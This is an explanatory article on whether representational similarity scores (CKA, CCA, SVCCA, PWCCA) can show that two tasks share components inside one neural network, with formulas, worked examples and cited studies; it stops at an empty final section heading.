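# Do CKA and canonical correlation scores show whether two tasks share machinery inside one neural network?

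## What the scores compute and what functional overlap means

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are statistical methods for measuring how similar two sets of measurements are. Machine learning researchers use them to compare tables of activity recorded inside neural networks. Each method takes two tables and produces a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the tables are identical apart from certain transformations that the method ignores. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) are variants of CCA. Researchers first used these scores to compare separate networks, different layers, or one network at several stages of training, and have since also used them to compare two tasks that a single network performs.

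Suppose a network performs tasks A and B, and the two tasks' activations in some layer have a similarity score of 0.9. Would damaging the parts that A depends on also damage B, and would further training on A change performance on B? People ask because they want to know whether a network can gain, lose or change one ability without disturbing another. Some study whether a second behaviour trained into a network competes with the first for capacity, the limited stock of units and weights that store what the network has learned.

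### Layers and activation matrices

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units (neurons), and each unit produces one number per input, called its activation. Recording the p units of one layer on n inputs gives an activation matrix X with one row per input and one column per unit. A second recording, from another layer, network or task, gives a matrix Y that may have a different number of columns.

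*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the score of that name, treats a unit as the list of its n responses, a point in an n-dimensional space. A layer is the subspace that its units span. Layers of different widths lie in the same n-dimensional space, so a score can compare them without first matching units one to one. Each of the n responses is a row of data, and what counts as a row is partly a choice in a convolutional network, which applies the same filters, or channels, across an image. To compare two versions of the same layer, the paper treats each channel as a unit and each position in each image as a row. To compare different layers, it treats each channel at each position as a unit and each image as a row.

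All of the scores need paired inputs, so that row i of X and row i of Y concern the same item. Studies that measure how similar two systems are usually use paired data, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a review covering neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning. Two tasks with different inputs do not automatically provide such pairs.

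Two preparatory steps recur in the formulas. The first, centring, subtracts each column's mean from that column, so a unit with a high but constant activation contributes nothing. The centred matrix is $HX$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. From here on, X and Y are centred unless stated otherwise.

The second step is to find the principal components. Each input is a point in a space with one axis per unit. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most, and each later one is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation $X = U\Sigma V^\top$, finds them all at once. Each column $u_i$ of $U$ is component $i$'s pattern of responses across the inputs, scaled to length 1. The squared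 singular value $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along component $i$, so $\lambda_i / \sum_k \lambda_k$ is that component's share of the total variance.

### Functional overlap

Functional overlap is the degree to which two tasks depend on the same parts of a network. We can detect this dependence only by changing the network, either by removing part of it or by training it further.

Ablation means removing or silencing units, directions or larger components and measuring the loss of performance. In cross-task ablation a researcher finds what one task relies on, removes it, and measures the damage to another task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, put this into a formula for language models. They work with circuits, a circuit being the set of components and connections that researchers identify as the cause of a model's behaviour on a task. The drop on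 task A after the removal of task B's circuit is

$$\Delta_A^B = \mathrm{acc}_A(\text{intact model}) - \mathrm{acc}_A(\text{model without B's circuit}).$$

They compare $\Delta_A^A$, the harm to A from removing its own circuit, with the average of $\Delta_A^B$ over all the other tasks, and call the difference the specificity gap. If A loses 40 points of accuracy without its own circuit and 38 on average without another task's, the gap is 2 points, and the circuits contain little that is specific to A.

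Removing any large part of a network tends to hurt performance, so Li and Subramani also remove a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same size and mix of component types as the circuit. They count only the damage beyond what this random removal causes as the circuit's effect. Without this control, two tasks can seem to share machinery merely because removing any large part of the network hurts both.

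How much two tasks appear to overlap also depends on the size of the components in their circuits. Li and Subramani studied six tasks in each of five models, first building circuits from whole attention heads (which move information between positions in a text) and whole MLP blocks (which transform the information at each position). The specificity gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another, so removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. When they built circuits from single neurons within the MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit did far more harm than removing another's. The method matters too. With whole components, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

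Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a similarly sharp separation at the level of neurons, in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, they picked the 0.1% of neurons estimated to have the most influence, replaced those neurons' activations with their values on an altered version of the input, and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks were in the same domain, such as formal reasoning, and by 2.5% when they were in different domains.

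Single units may be the wrong parts to examine when looking for functional overlap. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next, on two tasks that share no computational requirements. In networks with one activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output), 74% of units specialised in one of the tasks, and removing one task's units selectively harmed that task. In networks with another activation function, only 30% of units specialised, and removing units damaged both tasks. In those networks, the tasks could be separated only by decomposing the activity into directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. A claim about functional overlap is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of part, such as units or directions.

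The other test is training. Interference is a loss of performance on one task that training on another causes, and transfer is a gain from the same source. To measure interference, train the network on A, record its accuracy on A, train it on B, and record its accuracy on A again:

$$\text{interference} = \mathrm{acc}_A(\text{after A}) - \mathrm{acc}_A(\text{after A, then B}).$$

Forward transfer is how much better a network does on B if it learned A first than if it had the same training on B alone. Interference is negative transfer from B back to A, and severe interference is called catastrophic forgetting. Studies of forgetting have used CKA from *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) to *RL's Razor* (2025), which examines forgetting after a model is fine-tuned.

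Ablation and retraining can give different answers about whether two tasks, A and B, share machinery. If both tasks rely on the same units for the same computation, removing those units ruins both, yet training on B may leave A intact or even improve it because both need the same weights. Training on B can also harm A when the tasks rely on separate units and ablation finds no cross-damage, since training adjusts any weight that reduces the error on B, including weights that A needs and B did not use before. Ablation can miss a shared mechanism if the network holds two copies of it, because removing one copy may hurt neither task. Ablation also tests the network as it stands, while interference from retraining depends on the amount of new training, the size of the weight changes and the data. Predictions based on a similarity score should therefore be specific about whether they concern ablation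 damage or interference from retraining.

Functional overlap is different from "functional similarity", the term Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) use in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, for the resemblance between two models' outputs. They call the resemblance between the models' activations "representational similarity", and warn that the two need not correlate, since similar outputs can come from dissimilar activations and dissimilar outputs from similar activations. Their survey is about comparing separate networks. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) also compared separate networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, training thousands of recurrent networks on three simple tasks. They found that a trained and an untrained network of the same design could be more alike, as measured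 by SVCCA, than two trained networks of different designs.

### The canonical correlation scores

CCA looks for patterns of response that both activation matrices contain. It first chooses a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y so that the two resulting lists of n numbers correlate as strongly as possible. This correlation is $\rho_1$. Then it looks for the next best pair, under the condition that each new list is uncorrelated with the earlier lists from its own side:

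$$\rho_i = \max_{w_X^i,\, w_Y^i} \mathrm{corr}(Xw_X^i,\; Yw_Y^i).$$

The search ends after $c$ pairs, where $c$ is the number of units in the narrower layer. The usual summary is the mean correlation, $\bar\rho = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i \rho_i$. Some papers average the squares $\rho_i^2$ instead, which gives a lower value unless every correlation is 0 or 1, so anyone reporting "the CCA similarity" should specify which average they used.

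In practice no search takes place. The correlations are the singular values of the matrix

$$(X^\top X)^{-1/2}\,(X^\top Y)\,(Y^\top Y)^{-1/2}.$$

The middle factor measures how each unit of X varies with each unit of Y. The outer factors rescale both sides until every direction has the same variance. This rescaling lets CCA find shared structure that a unit-by-unit comparison would miss, but it also gives a low-variance direction as much weight in the average as the highest-variance one.

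SVCCA deals with the faint directions by discarding them. Raghu and colleagues motivate the step with three imaginary layers. Layer P has 50 dimensions. Layer Q has 200, of which 50 match P exactly and 150 are noise. Layer R also has 200, of which 50 match P and the other 150 carry useful information. CCA gives the same correlations for P with Q as for P with R, although P captures everything of value in Q and only a quarter of R. The remedy has three steps:

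1. Find the principal components of X and of Y separately, and keep in each the smallest number that together explain 99% of the variance.
2. Run CCA on the two reduced matrices.
3. Average the correlations that result.

The 99% cutoff is a convention, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe about 95% as typical. Raghu and colleagues apply the 99% in two ways. Their main text uses 99% of the variance, but the procedure in their appendix adds up the singular values, without squaring them, until the sum reaches 99% of the total, which usually keeps more directions. Their experiments suggest that a few directions can preserve most of a layer's contribution to accuracy. In an image classifier, projecting a 512-unit layer onto its top 25 SVCCA directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer, with no retraining.

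PWCCA keeps every direction and changes the average. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared a layer at successive moments of training with the same layer at the end. Many of the canonical correlations went on changing long after the network's performance had settled. Directions that stabilised early stayed stable, and the rest kept drifting, which the three researchers took as a sign that the drifting directions were noise. A plain mean gives such directions an equal vote and so understates the similarity. Their alternative gives each correlation a weight according to how much of the original activations its direction accounts for:

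$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j \rangle|.$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of responses $Xw_X^i$, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the j-th column of X, the responses of one unit. On artificial data that mixed a known shared signal with a growing proportion of unshared noise, the plain mean dropped quickly, SVCCA did better, and PWCCA stayed closest to the true value. But the weights come from X alone, so PWCCA of X with Y generally differs from PWCCA of Y with X.

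### Centered kernel alignment

CKA begins with the inputs instead of the units. For each pair of inputs, take the layer's two rows of activations and compute their dot product, which is large when the layer responds to both inputs strongly and in the same way. The results fill an n-by-n table, the Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$. Do the same for the other recording to get $L = YY^\top$. Since both tables have one row and one column per input, they have the same shape however many units each layer has. Linear CKA is the normalised agreement between them: multiply the tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the size of each table,

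$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The second form gives the same number from tables of units by units, and is quicker to compute when there are many inputs and few units. The norms in the denominator are not squared. The formula printed in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* squares them, evidently by mistake, since a matrix would then generally fail to score 1 against itself.

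The score entered neural network research with Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who took the name from earlier work on kernels and pointed out that the linear version coincides with statistics from 1951 and 1976. They also showed how it relates to CCA. In terms of the principal components of the two matrices,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \sum_i\sum_j \hat\lambda_X^i\,\hat\lambda_Y^j\,s_{ij}^2,$$

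where $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of $u_X^i$ and $u_Y^j$, and each $\hat\lambda$ is the component's $\lambda$ divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared $\lambda$s of the same matrix. Removing the $\hat\lambda$ terms from this formula and dividing by the number of units in the narrower layer gives the mean squared canonical correlation. Linear CKA is in effect a version of CCA that weights each match between components in proportion to the variance of both.

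Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with a nonlinear measure of similarity between inputs, usually the Gaussian or RBF kernel,

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $x_i$ now denotes the row of activations for input i. The value is 1 for two inputs with identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. After filling K and L with these values, the researcher centres both tables (as $HKH$ and $HLH$) and applies the same normalised agreement. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast similarity fades: when it is small, only close neighbours count. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, separately for each matrix, and tried 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. They found that the linear and Gaussian versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear one by default. *RL's Razor* also describes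 a more local variant, which keeps only those pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both recordings.

The case for CKA rested largely on one test, which compared separate networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA, 11.1% for PWCCA and 1.4% for the mean canonical correlation. This advantage mostly disappeared with Transformer models trained to translate, where all the scores did reasonably well and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points recorded in each sublayer. Success on such a test shows that a score can match the same stage of processing across two networks,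 but not whether two tasks inside one network use the same parts.

### What each score leaves out of account

Researchers usually compare these scores with Procrustes distance, the difference that remains between two activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ after rotating or reflecting one to fit the other as closely as possible. It equals $\min_Q \|XQ - Y\|_F$, where $Q$ is the rotation or reflection. A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and larger values mean less similarity.

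Every score is unaffected by some differences between activation matrices. The table shows whether each score stays the same under three kinds of change, applied to one matrix or to each separately. Rotation here includes reflection, and uniform scaling multiplies all activations by one positive number. An invertible linear map is any linear mixing of the units that another linear map can undo, and it may stretch some directions and shrink others.

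| Score | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean correlation) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged only if the cut keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Kernel CKA (Gaussian) | unchanged | unchanged if the bandwidth is a fraction of the median distance | changes |
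| Procrustes distance | unchanged | changes, unless the researcher first scales both matrices to the same size | changes |

Unlike the other scores, PWCCA can change under rotation, because its weights sum absolute values over units and a rotation redistributes activity among the units. Kornblith and colleagues showed that with squared weights and squared correlations, the formula becomes the share of variance in X that a linear regression on Y explains, which rotation does not change.

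Researchers disagree about which changes to a representation should affect a score. Raghu and colleagues argued that a score should be unaffected by any invertible linear map, because the next layer's weights can undo the map and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues replied that such maps do not all affect training in the same way, since gradient descent learns first along the directions of greatest variance. They added that such a score becomes uninformative when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Both arguments concern separate networks, each with its own later layers that can undo a map. Two tasks in one network may share those later layers, and a score unaffected by rotation can reach 1 even when the tasks use different units of the same layer.

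### A worked example

Suppose a network has four inputs and one unit for each task. The unit's activations are X = (1, 1, −1, −1) on task A and Y = (2, 0, −2, 0) on task B. Both lists have a mean of zero. Their dot product is 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 4. The length of X is √4 = 2 and the length of Y is √8 ≈ 2.83, so the correlation is 4 / (2 × 2.83) ≈ 0.71. With only one pair of directions, CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA all give 0.71.

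Linear CKA is the squared dot product divided by the product of the two squared lengths, which here is 16 / (4 × 8) = 0.5. The Gram matrices give the same result. Every entry of $XX^\top$ is 1 or −1, and $YY^\top$ has only four nonzero entries, each 4 or −4 with the same sign as the matching entry of $XX^\top$. The entrywise products sum to 16 and the Frobenius norms are 4 and 8, so the score is again 16/32 = 0.5. With one unit per task, linear CKA is always the square of the correlation. A CKA of 0.5 and a CCA of 0.71 can therefore describe the same data, so it is a mistake to compare raw scores across methods.

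Kernel CKA depends on the bandwidth $\sigma$ even here. The median distance between inputs is 2 for both tasks. The score is 0.46 when $\sigma$ equals that median and 0.32 when $\sigma$ is half of it. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the score approaches the linear CKA value of 0.5.

The scores can differ much more with just two units per task. Let a = (1, 1, −1, −1), b = (1, −1, 1, −1) and c = (1, −1, −1, 1) be three uncorrelated response patterns. Both tasks contain a, task A also contains b, and task B also contains c. In the first case, the shared pattern is ten times as strong as the private ones, so the units carry 10a and b for task A, and 10a and c for task B. In the second case, the private patterns are ten times as strong as the shared one, so the units carry a and 10b for task A, and a and 10c for task B.

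| Score | Shared pattern strong | Shared pattern weak |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean correlation) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SVCCA, 99% of summed singular values | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The canonical correlations are 1 and 0 in both cases, so their mean does not distinguish the cases. The strong pattern holds 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA drops the weak one and compares what is left. Under the appendix's rule, the strong pattern reaches only 10/11 of the total, so SVCCA keeps both patterns and the score returns to 0.50. In each case, one of task A's two patterns also occurs in task B. Whether B would fail without that pattern depends on how the next layer uses it, and none of the five calculations includes the next layer's weights.

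## Applying the scores to two tasks in the same network

The scores need paired inputs, so anyone comparing two tasks must first decide which input of task A to pair with which input of task B. Some researchers give the network the same stimuli under different instructions, and others use translations of the same sentences. Some train a separate network on each task, and at least one study paired the rows of two unrelated datasets arbitrarily.

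### The same stimuli with different task cues

The cleanest design keeps the stimulus fixed and changes only the instruction. For example, a network receives a red triangle with a cue to report its colour, and later the same triangle with a cue to report its shape. Row i of both matrices then corresponds to the same picture, and any difference between the matrices comes from the cue. *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (2026) uses stimuli of this kind. Each of its tasks combines a sensory cue (attend to colour or to shape) with a motor cue (which finger to respond with), and the paired tasks differ in only one of the two.

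Translation models allow the same design on a larger scale. In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) studied one Transformer of 375 million parameters that translates between English and 102 other languages. A marker at the start of each source sentence names the target language, so the same English sentence can enter the network once with a marker for Russian and once with a marker for Turkish. They found that representations of identical English sentences with different target languages grew further apart with each layer of the encoder (the half of the model that processes the source text).

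This design works only when both tasks accept the same inputs. If task A never receives any of task B's inputs, a researcher can still run B's inputs under A's cue, but the network does not use the resulting activations to perform A.

### Parallel sentences and matched events

Two languages have no sentences in common, so Kudugunta and colleagues built a test set of nearly 3,000 sentences, each available in every language of the model. They put translations of the same sentence in the same row of the two matrices being compared. In all the earlier uses of SVCCA they knew of, both matrices came from the same data.

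Translations differ in length and word order, so their words do not line up. The researchers therefore averaged the activations over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each sentence, which amounts to assuming that each token is equally likely to correspond to any token of the translation. They then computed SVCCA for every pair of languages at each layer.

The languages grouped by family, and within families by branch. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours even though they share no word pieces, because one is written in Cyrillic script and the other in Roman. When the model translated into English, its representations of the source languages became more similar towards the top of the encoder but remained far from identical. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) reports scores of around 0.5 to 0.6.

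How a researcher forms the rows can change the result. For the English sentences, whose tokens do line up across target languages, Kudugunta and colleagues also tried one row per token. The top encoder layer then no longer showed the divergence that appeared with averaged sentences, and they suspected the token-level method was at fault. Studies of mBERT, a multilingual language model, also disagreed. One group concluded that its representations of different languages diverge with depth, while others found that they converge and separate only slightly near the end. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, trace the disagreement to how the groups turned a sentence into a single row and whether they used PWCCA or another score.

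Even with good pairs, the scores alone do not show what the similarity is good for. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) objects that this line of work did not measure the effect for each language, and mostly related similarity to language families, with less attention to how knowledge moves between languages.

Tasks that share neither stimuli nor meanings may still share events. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) describes a simulated rodent that a neural network controls in several tasks. The rodent runs and spins in more than one of them, so the researchers compared the network's activity during those shared behaviours. Activity in the policy layers, near the output, was more similar across tasks than activity in the network's core, which was largely distinct from task to task. Rows matched this way share a type of movement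 but not the same moment or surroundings, so a low score could reflect different circumstances as well as different machinery.

### Separate networks standing in for two tasks

Some researchers train one network per task and compare the networks. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 48 small Transformers, three for each of 16 properties of permutations (reorderings of the numbers 1 to n). Two of these properties are the number of descents (places where an entry is larger than the next) and the number of recoils (descents in the inverse permutation). They gave all the networks the same 4,096 permutations and computed linear CKA from the activations just before the token that names the property. CKA averaged 0.1375 for eight pairs of mathematically related properties and 0.0903 for the other 112 pairs, a difference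 unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.015).

They then changed only how the inputs were paired. The descents network still received a permutation, but the recoils network received its inverse, which has as many recoils as the original has descents. In all eight related pairs, the correct transformation gave a higher CKA than either the unchanged permutation or a wrong transformation. Networks trained on two tasks can therefore organise their inputs in related ways that appear only when the rows are matched in one particular way, and someone who did not know the mathematics would have had no reason to try that matching.

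The design has other limits. When each network learned four properties, CKA did not rise consistently with the number of related properties between the two sets. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found that networks trained on the same task from different random starting points can differ considerably, so a low score between tasks is hard to interpret without a same-task comparison. The two networks also share no units. Comparing them shows which representations each task tends to produce when learned alone, but a network that learned both tasks might merge those representations or keep them separate.

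### Unrelated datasets with arbitrary pairs

Vance and Flynn (2024), in *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity*, used CKA to compare one network's activations on two datasets. They trained networks to estimate heart rate from video on each of 21 datasets, tested each network on the other datasets, and looked for a score that would predict the error on a new dataset. One candidate was the CKA between a layer's activations on the training dataset and the same layer's activations on the new one, averaged over layers. If this score worked, the error should have risen as the similarity fell.

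Similarity was only weakly related to error, with a correlation that averaged −0.125 and ranged from −0.506 to 0.287 depending on the training dataset. Vance and Flynn had expected this problem. Clips in the same row of two datasets have no connection to each other, and differences such as the phase of the pulse were much larger than the differences they wanted to measure. The only dataset that stood out was an extreme case, in which pulsating light on people's faces had been used to fool the system.

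Two alternatives with properly matched rows did much better. When two networks processed the same dataset, their CKA correlated with the error at −0.896. The other alternative compared every pair of layers within one network, once on each dataset, and the average gap between the two resulting tables of CKA scores correlated with the error at 0.781. Each of those scores comes from a single dataset, so its rows are correctly matched. The study involves only one task, heart rate estimation, so it is evidence about pairing but not about whether two tasks share machinery.

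When inputs from two datasets are paired arbitrarily, the score can depend on the pairing. Suppose one unit responds (1, 1, −1, −1) to four inputs from dataset A and gives the same four responses to four inputs from dataset B. If no input of A belongs with any input of B, all 24 ways of pairing them are equally valid. Linear CKA is 1 for eight of these pairings and 0 for the other sixteen, even though the activations are the same.

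The average over all pairings has a simple form. Averaging B's Gram matrix $L$ over every reordering of its inputs turns it into $\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,L}{n-1}H$, where $H$ is the centring matrix and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. All information about which inputs resemble which has gone. Putting this into the formula for linear CKA gives

$$\text{average CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{d_A\,d_B}}{n-1}, \qquad d = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

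Here $d$ is the effective number of dimensions, computed from the $\lambda_i$ of each dataset's principal components. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one component, and k if the variance is spread evenly over k components. In the small case both values of $d$ are 1 and the average is 1/3, or 8 out of 24. If both datasets have 50 effective dimensions, the average is about 0.05 with 1,000 inputs and about 0.51 with 100. CCA has the same weakness. For a layer of p units, with more than p inputs, the average of the mean squared correlation is p/(n − 1), so a 512-unit layer averages about 0.51 on 1,000 randomly paired inputs.

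If a researcher sorts each dataset by class before matching rows, and the layer separates the classes of both datasets well, both Gram matrices show the same blocks. CKA is then high because of how the rows were ordered.

### Units that do correspond

Even if the pairing is sound, CKA, SVCCA and CCA ignore rotation. This is reasonable when comparing two networks, because unit 7 of one has no particular relation to unit 7 of the other, so the comparison should not depend on which unit does what. That reason doesn't apply when both matrices come from one layer, because the two tasks share unit 7 and its outgoing connections.

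Take a layer of four units and four stimuli, each shown under both tasks. Rows are stimuli and columns are units:

$$X_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Units 1 and 2 have the same response pattern under task A as units 3 and 4 have under task B. The dot product between any two rows is the same in both matrices, so the Gram matrices are identical and linear CKA is 1. Both canonical correlations are also 1 when the silent units are left out of the calculation. Despite these scores, the two tasks have no functional overlap in this layer. Removing units 1 and 2 destroys everything the layer contributes to A but leaves $X_B$ unchanged, because those units are already at zero under B.

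CKA and CCA can also be 0 when two tasks share a unit. Suppose both tasks depend on unit 1, which responds (1, 1, −1, −1) to the four stimuli under task A and (1, −1, 1, −1) under task B. The two response patterns are uncorrelated, so both scores are 0, even though removing unit 1 harms both tasks.

Del and Fishel made the same argument about languages in one model. A classifier trained on English sentences learns a weight for each unit, and it works on French only if the same units respond to French sentences in a similar way. Their measure, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), correlates each unit's responses under one language with its responses under the other, then averages the absolute values. ANC would distinguish the two tasks in the four-unit example, where no unit is active under both. It would still give 0 in the one-unit example, because it also relies on paired inputs.

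Del and Fishel's experiment exposes a different fault in CKA, however. They trained three versions of a multilingual model that differed only in where they placed normalisation steps (operations that rescale activations), and then trained each to judge how pairs of English sentences relate. All three had similar accuracy, at 0.79 to 0.81 in English and 0.70 to 0.72 in French and Bulgarian. In one version, CKA between English and the other languages was near zero from layer 6 to layer 12, even though in those layers the nearest of 10,000 French sentences to an English sentence was its translation more than half the time. CKA's insensitivity to rotation cannot explain a score that is too low, since it can only hide differences. Del and Fishel suspected that the cause was the way CKA weights high-variance directions. SVCCA and PWCCA, which weight them differently, gave scores of 0.5 to 0.8 for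 the same layers.

Later evidence also suggests that matching units adds little in this setting. *From Neurons to Semantics* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) scored the similarity between English and other languages in seven language models, using 100 parallel sentences per language, and correlated the scores with two measures of how well knowledge carries over between languages. ANC, which compares unit by unit, reached a correlation of 0.85, well above CKA (0.68) but barely above SVCCA (0.84). Languages that a model learned together may already use the same directions. If so, a score that ignores rotation loses nothing.

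### Feature-space overlap

A measure of whether two tasks use the same directions of a layer should compare units with units. For each task, compute the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X$ from centred activations. It has one row and one column per unit, its diagonal holds each unit's variance, and the other entries show which units vary together. Feature-space overlap is the normalised agreement between the two matrices:

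$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(C_A C_B)}{\|C_A\|_F\,\|C_B\|_F}.$$

The score is 0 when the two tasks use directions at right angles to each other, and 1 when one task's covariance matrix is a multiple of the other's. Radio engineers subtract this score from 1 to get the correlation matrix distance, which they use to compare the states of a changing channel. The documentation of aspcol, a software library that includes this distance, describes a distance of 0 as equality up to scaling.

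In the four-unit example, $C_A$ has ones in its first two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, and $C_B$ has ones in its last two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. Their product is zero, so the overlap is 0/(√2 × √2) = 0. In the one-unit example, both covariances are 1, so the overlap is 1/(1 × 1) = 1. Both scores agree with the ablation results.

Feature-space overlap needs no pairing between the two datasets because $\mathrm{tr}(C_A C_B)$ is proportional to $\|X_A X_B^\top\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared dot products between every input of A and every input of B. Reordering either dataset therefore changes nothing, and the datasets may differ in size. The numerator of linear CKA is $\|X_B^\top X_A\|_F^2$, which multiplies the same matrices in the other order and makes sense only if their rows are paired. CKA compares how principal components respond across inputs, whereas feature-space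 overlap compares their directions across units. The overlap is unchanged when both matrices are rotated in the same way, but not when only one is rotated. The dot products between the inputs of two tasks also appear, without centring, in theoretical accounts of forgetting such as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* and *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020).

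Even when the overlap is 0, removing a single unit can affect both tasks. Suppose units 1 and 2 both respond (1, 1, −1, −1) under A, while under B unit 1 responds (1, −1, 1, −1) and unit 2 responds with the opposite signs. Task A uses the sum of the two units and task B uses their difference. These directions are at right angles, so the overlap is 0. CKA is also 0. But removing unit 1 halves the signal for both tasks. A researcher who plans to remove whole units can instead compare just the diagonals of the two covariance matrices, which contain each unit's variance over a task's inputs and are equal here. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018) uses this variance, under the name task variance, to show how much each unit in one part of a network takes part in each task.

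All these measures are calculated from activity, and a unit's activity can vary during a task without contributing to the answer. High overlap is therefore consistent with both tasks depending on the same machinery, but does not prove that they do.

### The offset that centring removes

A task cue often shifts activity by the same amount for every stimulus. If task B's activations are task A's plus a constant vector $c$, so that $X_B = X_A + \mathbf{1}c^\top$, then centring gives $HX_B = HX_A$, because $H\mathbf{1} = 0$. CKA, CCA and feature-space overlap are then all exactly 1, however large the shift.

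Between separate networks this loss is usually harmless, since each network has its own bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) that can compensate for a shift. Two tasks in one network share the same biases, and a constant shift can decide which later units respond. Suppose unit 1 responds (1, 1, −1, −1) under both tasks. Unit 2 stays at 5 throughout task A and at 0 throughout task B, and unit 3 does the reverse. After centring, the two matrices are identical, and all three measures are 1. Now let a unit in the next layer add units 1 and 2, subtract 5, and output zero if the result is negative. It outputs (1, 1, 0, 0) under A and only zeros under B. Removing unit 2 makes the next-layer unit output only zeros under A and has no effect on B.

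Without centring, the feature-space overlap in this example falls from 1 to 1/626, or about 0.002, because the constant activity outweighs the shared pattern. Neither value fairly summarises a layer in which the tasks share one unit and differ in two.

Another option is to measure the offset separately. *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* defines "cue sensitivity" as the cosine similarity between a layer's mean activations under the two tasks. Despite the name, a high value means that the cue changed the average activity little. In the example above, the value is 0 because the means are (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5). Cue sensitivity depends only on the means, so it would not detect a change in how the layer distinguishes the stimuli, which is the only kind of change CKA detects.

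### One layer or several

These objections apply to one layer recorded under two tasks. Comparing layer 3 under task A with layer 6 under task B is closer to comparing two networks. The layers may have different numbers of units, in which case $C_A$ and $C_B$ differ in size and feature-space overlap is undefined. Even if the widths are equal, unit 7 of layer 3 need not correspond to unit 7 of layer 6, so a score that does not change under rotation is a reasonable choice. Transformers are a partial exception because each layer adds its output to a running total that is passed to the next layer, so the units keep some of their identity across layers.

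Comparisons across layers can show that two tasks arrange the stimuli similarly at different depths, but not which units to remove. Studies that use CKA within one network often report values layer by layer. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) does this for a network that learns to act in several related tasks. In such studies, readers have to check whether each value compares a layer with itself or with another layer.

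### Changing how units are organised while the scores stay the same

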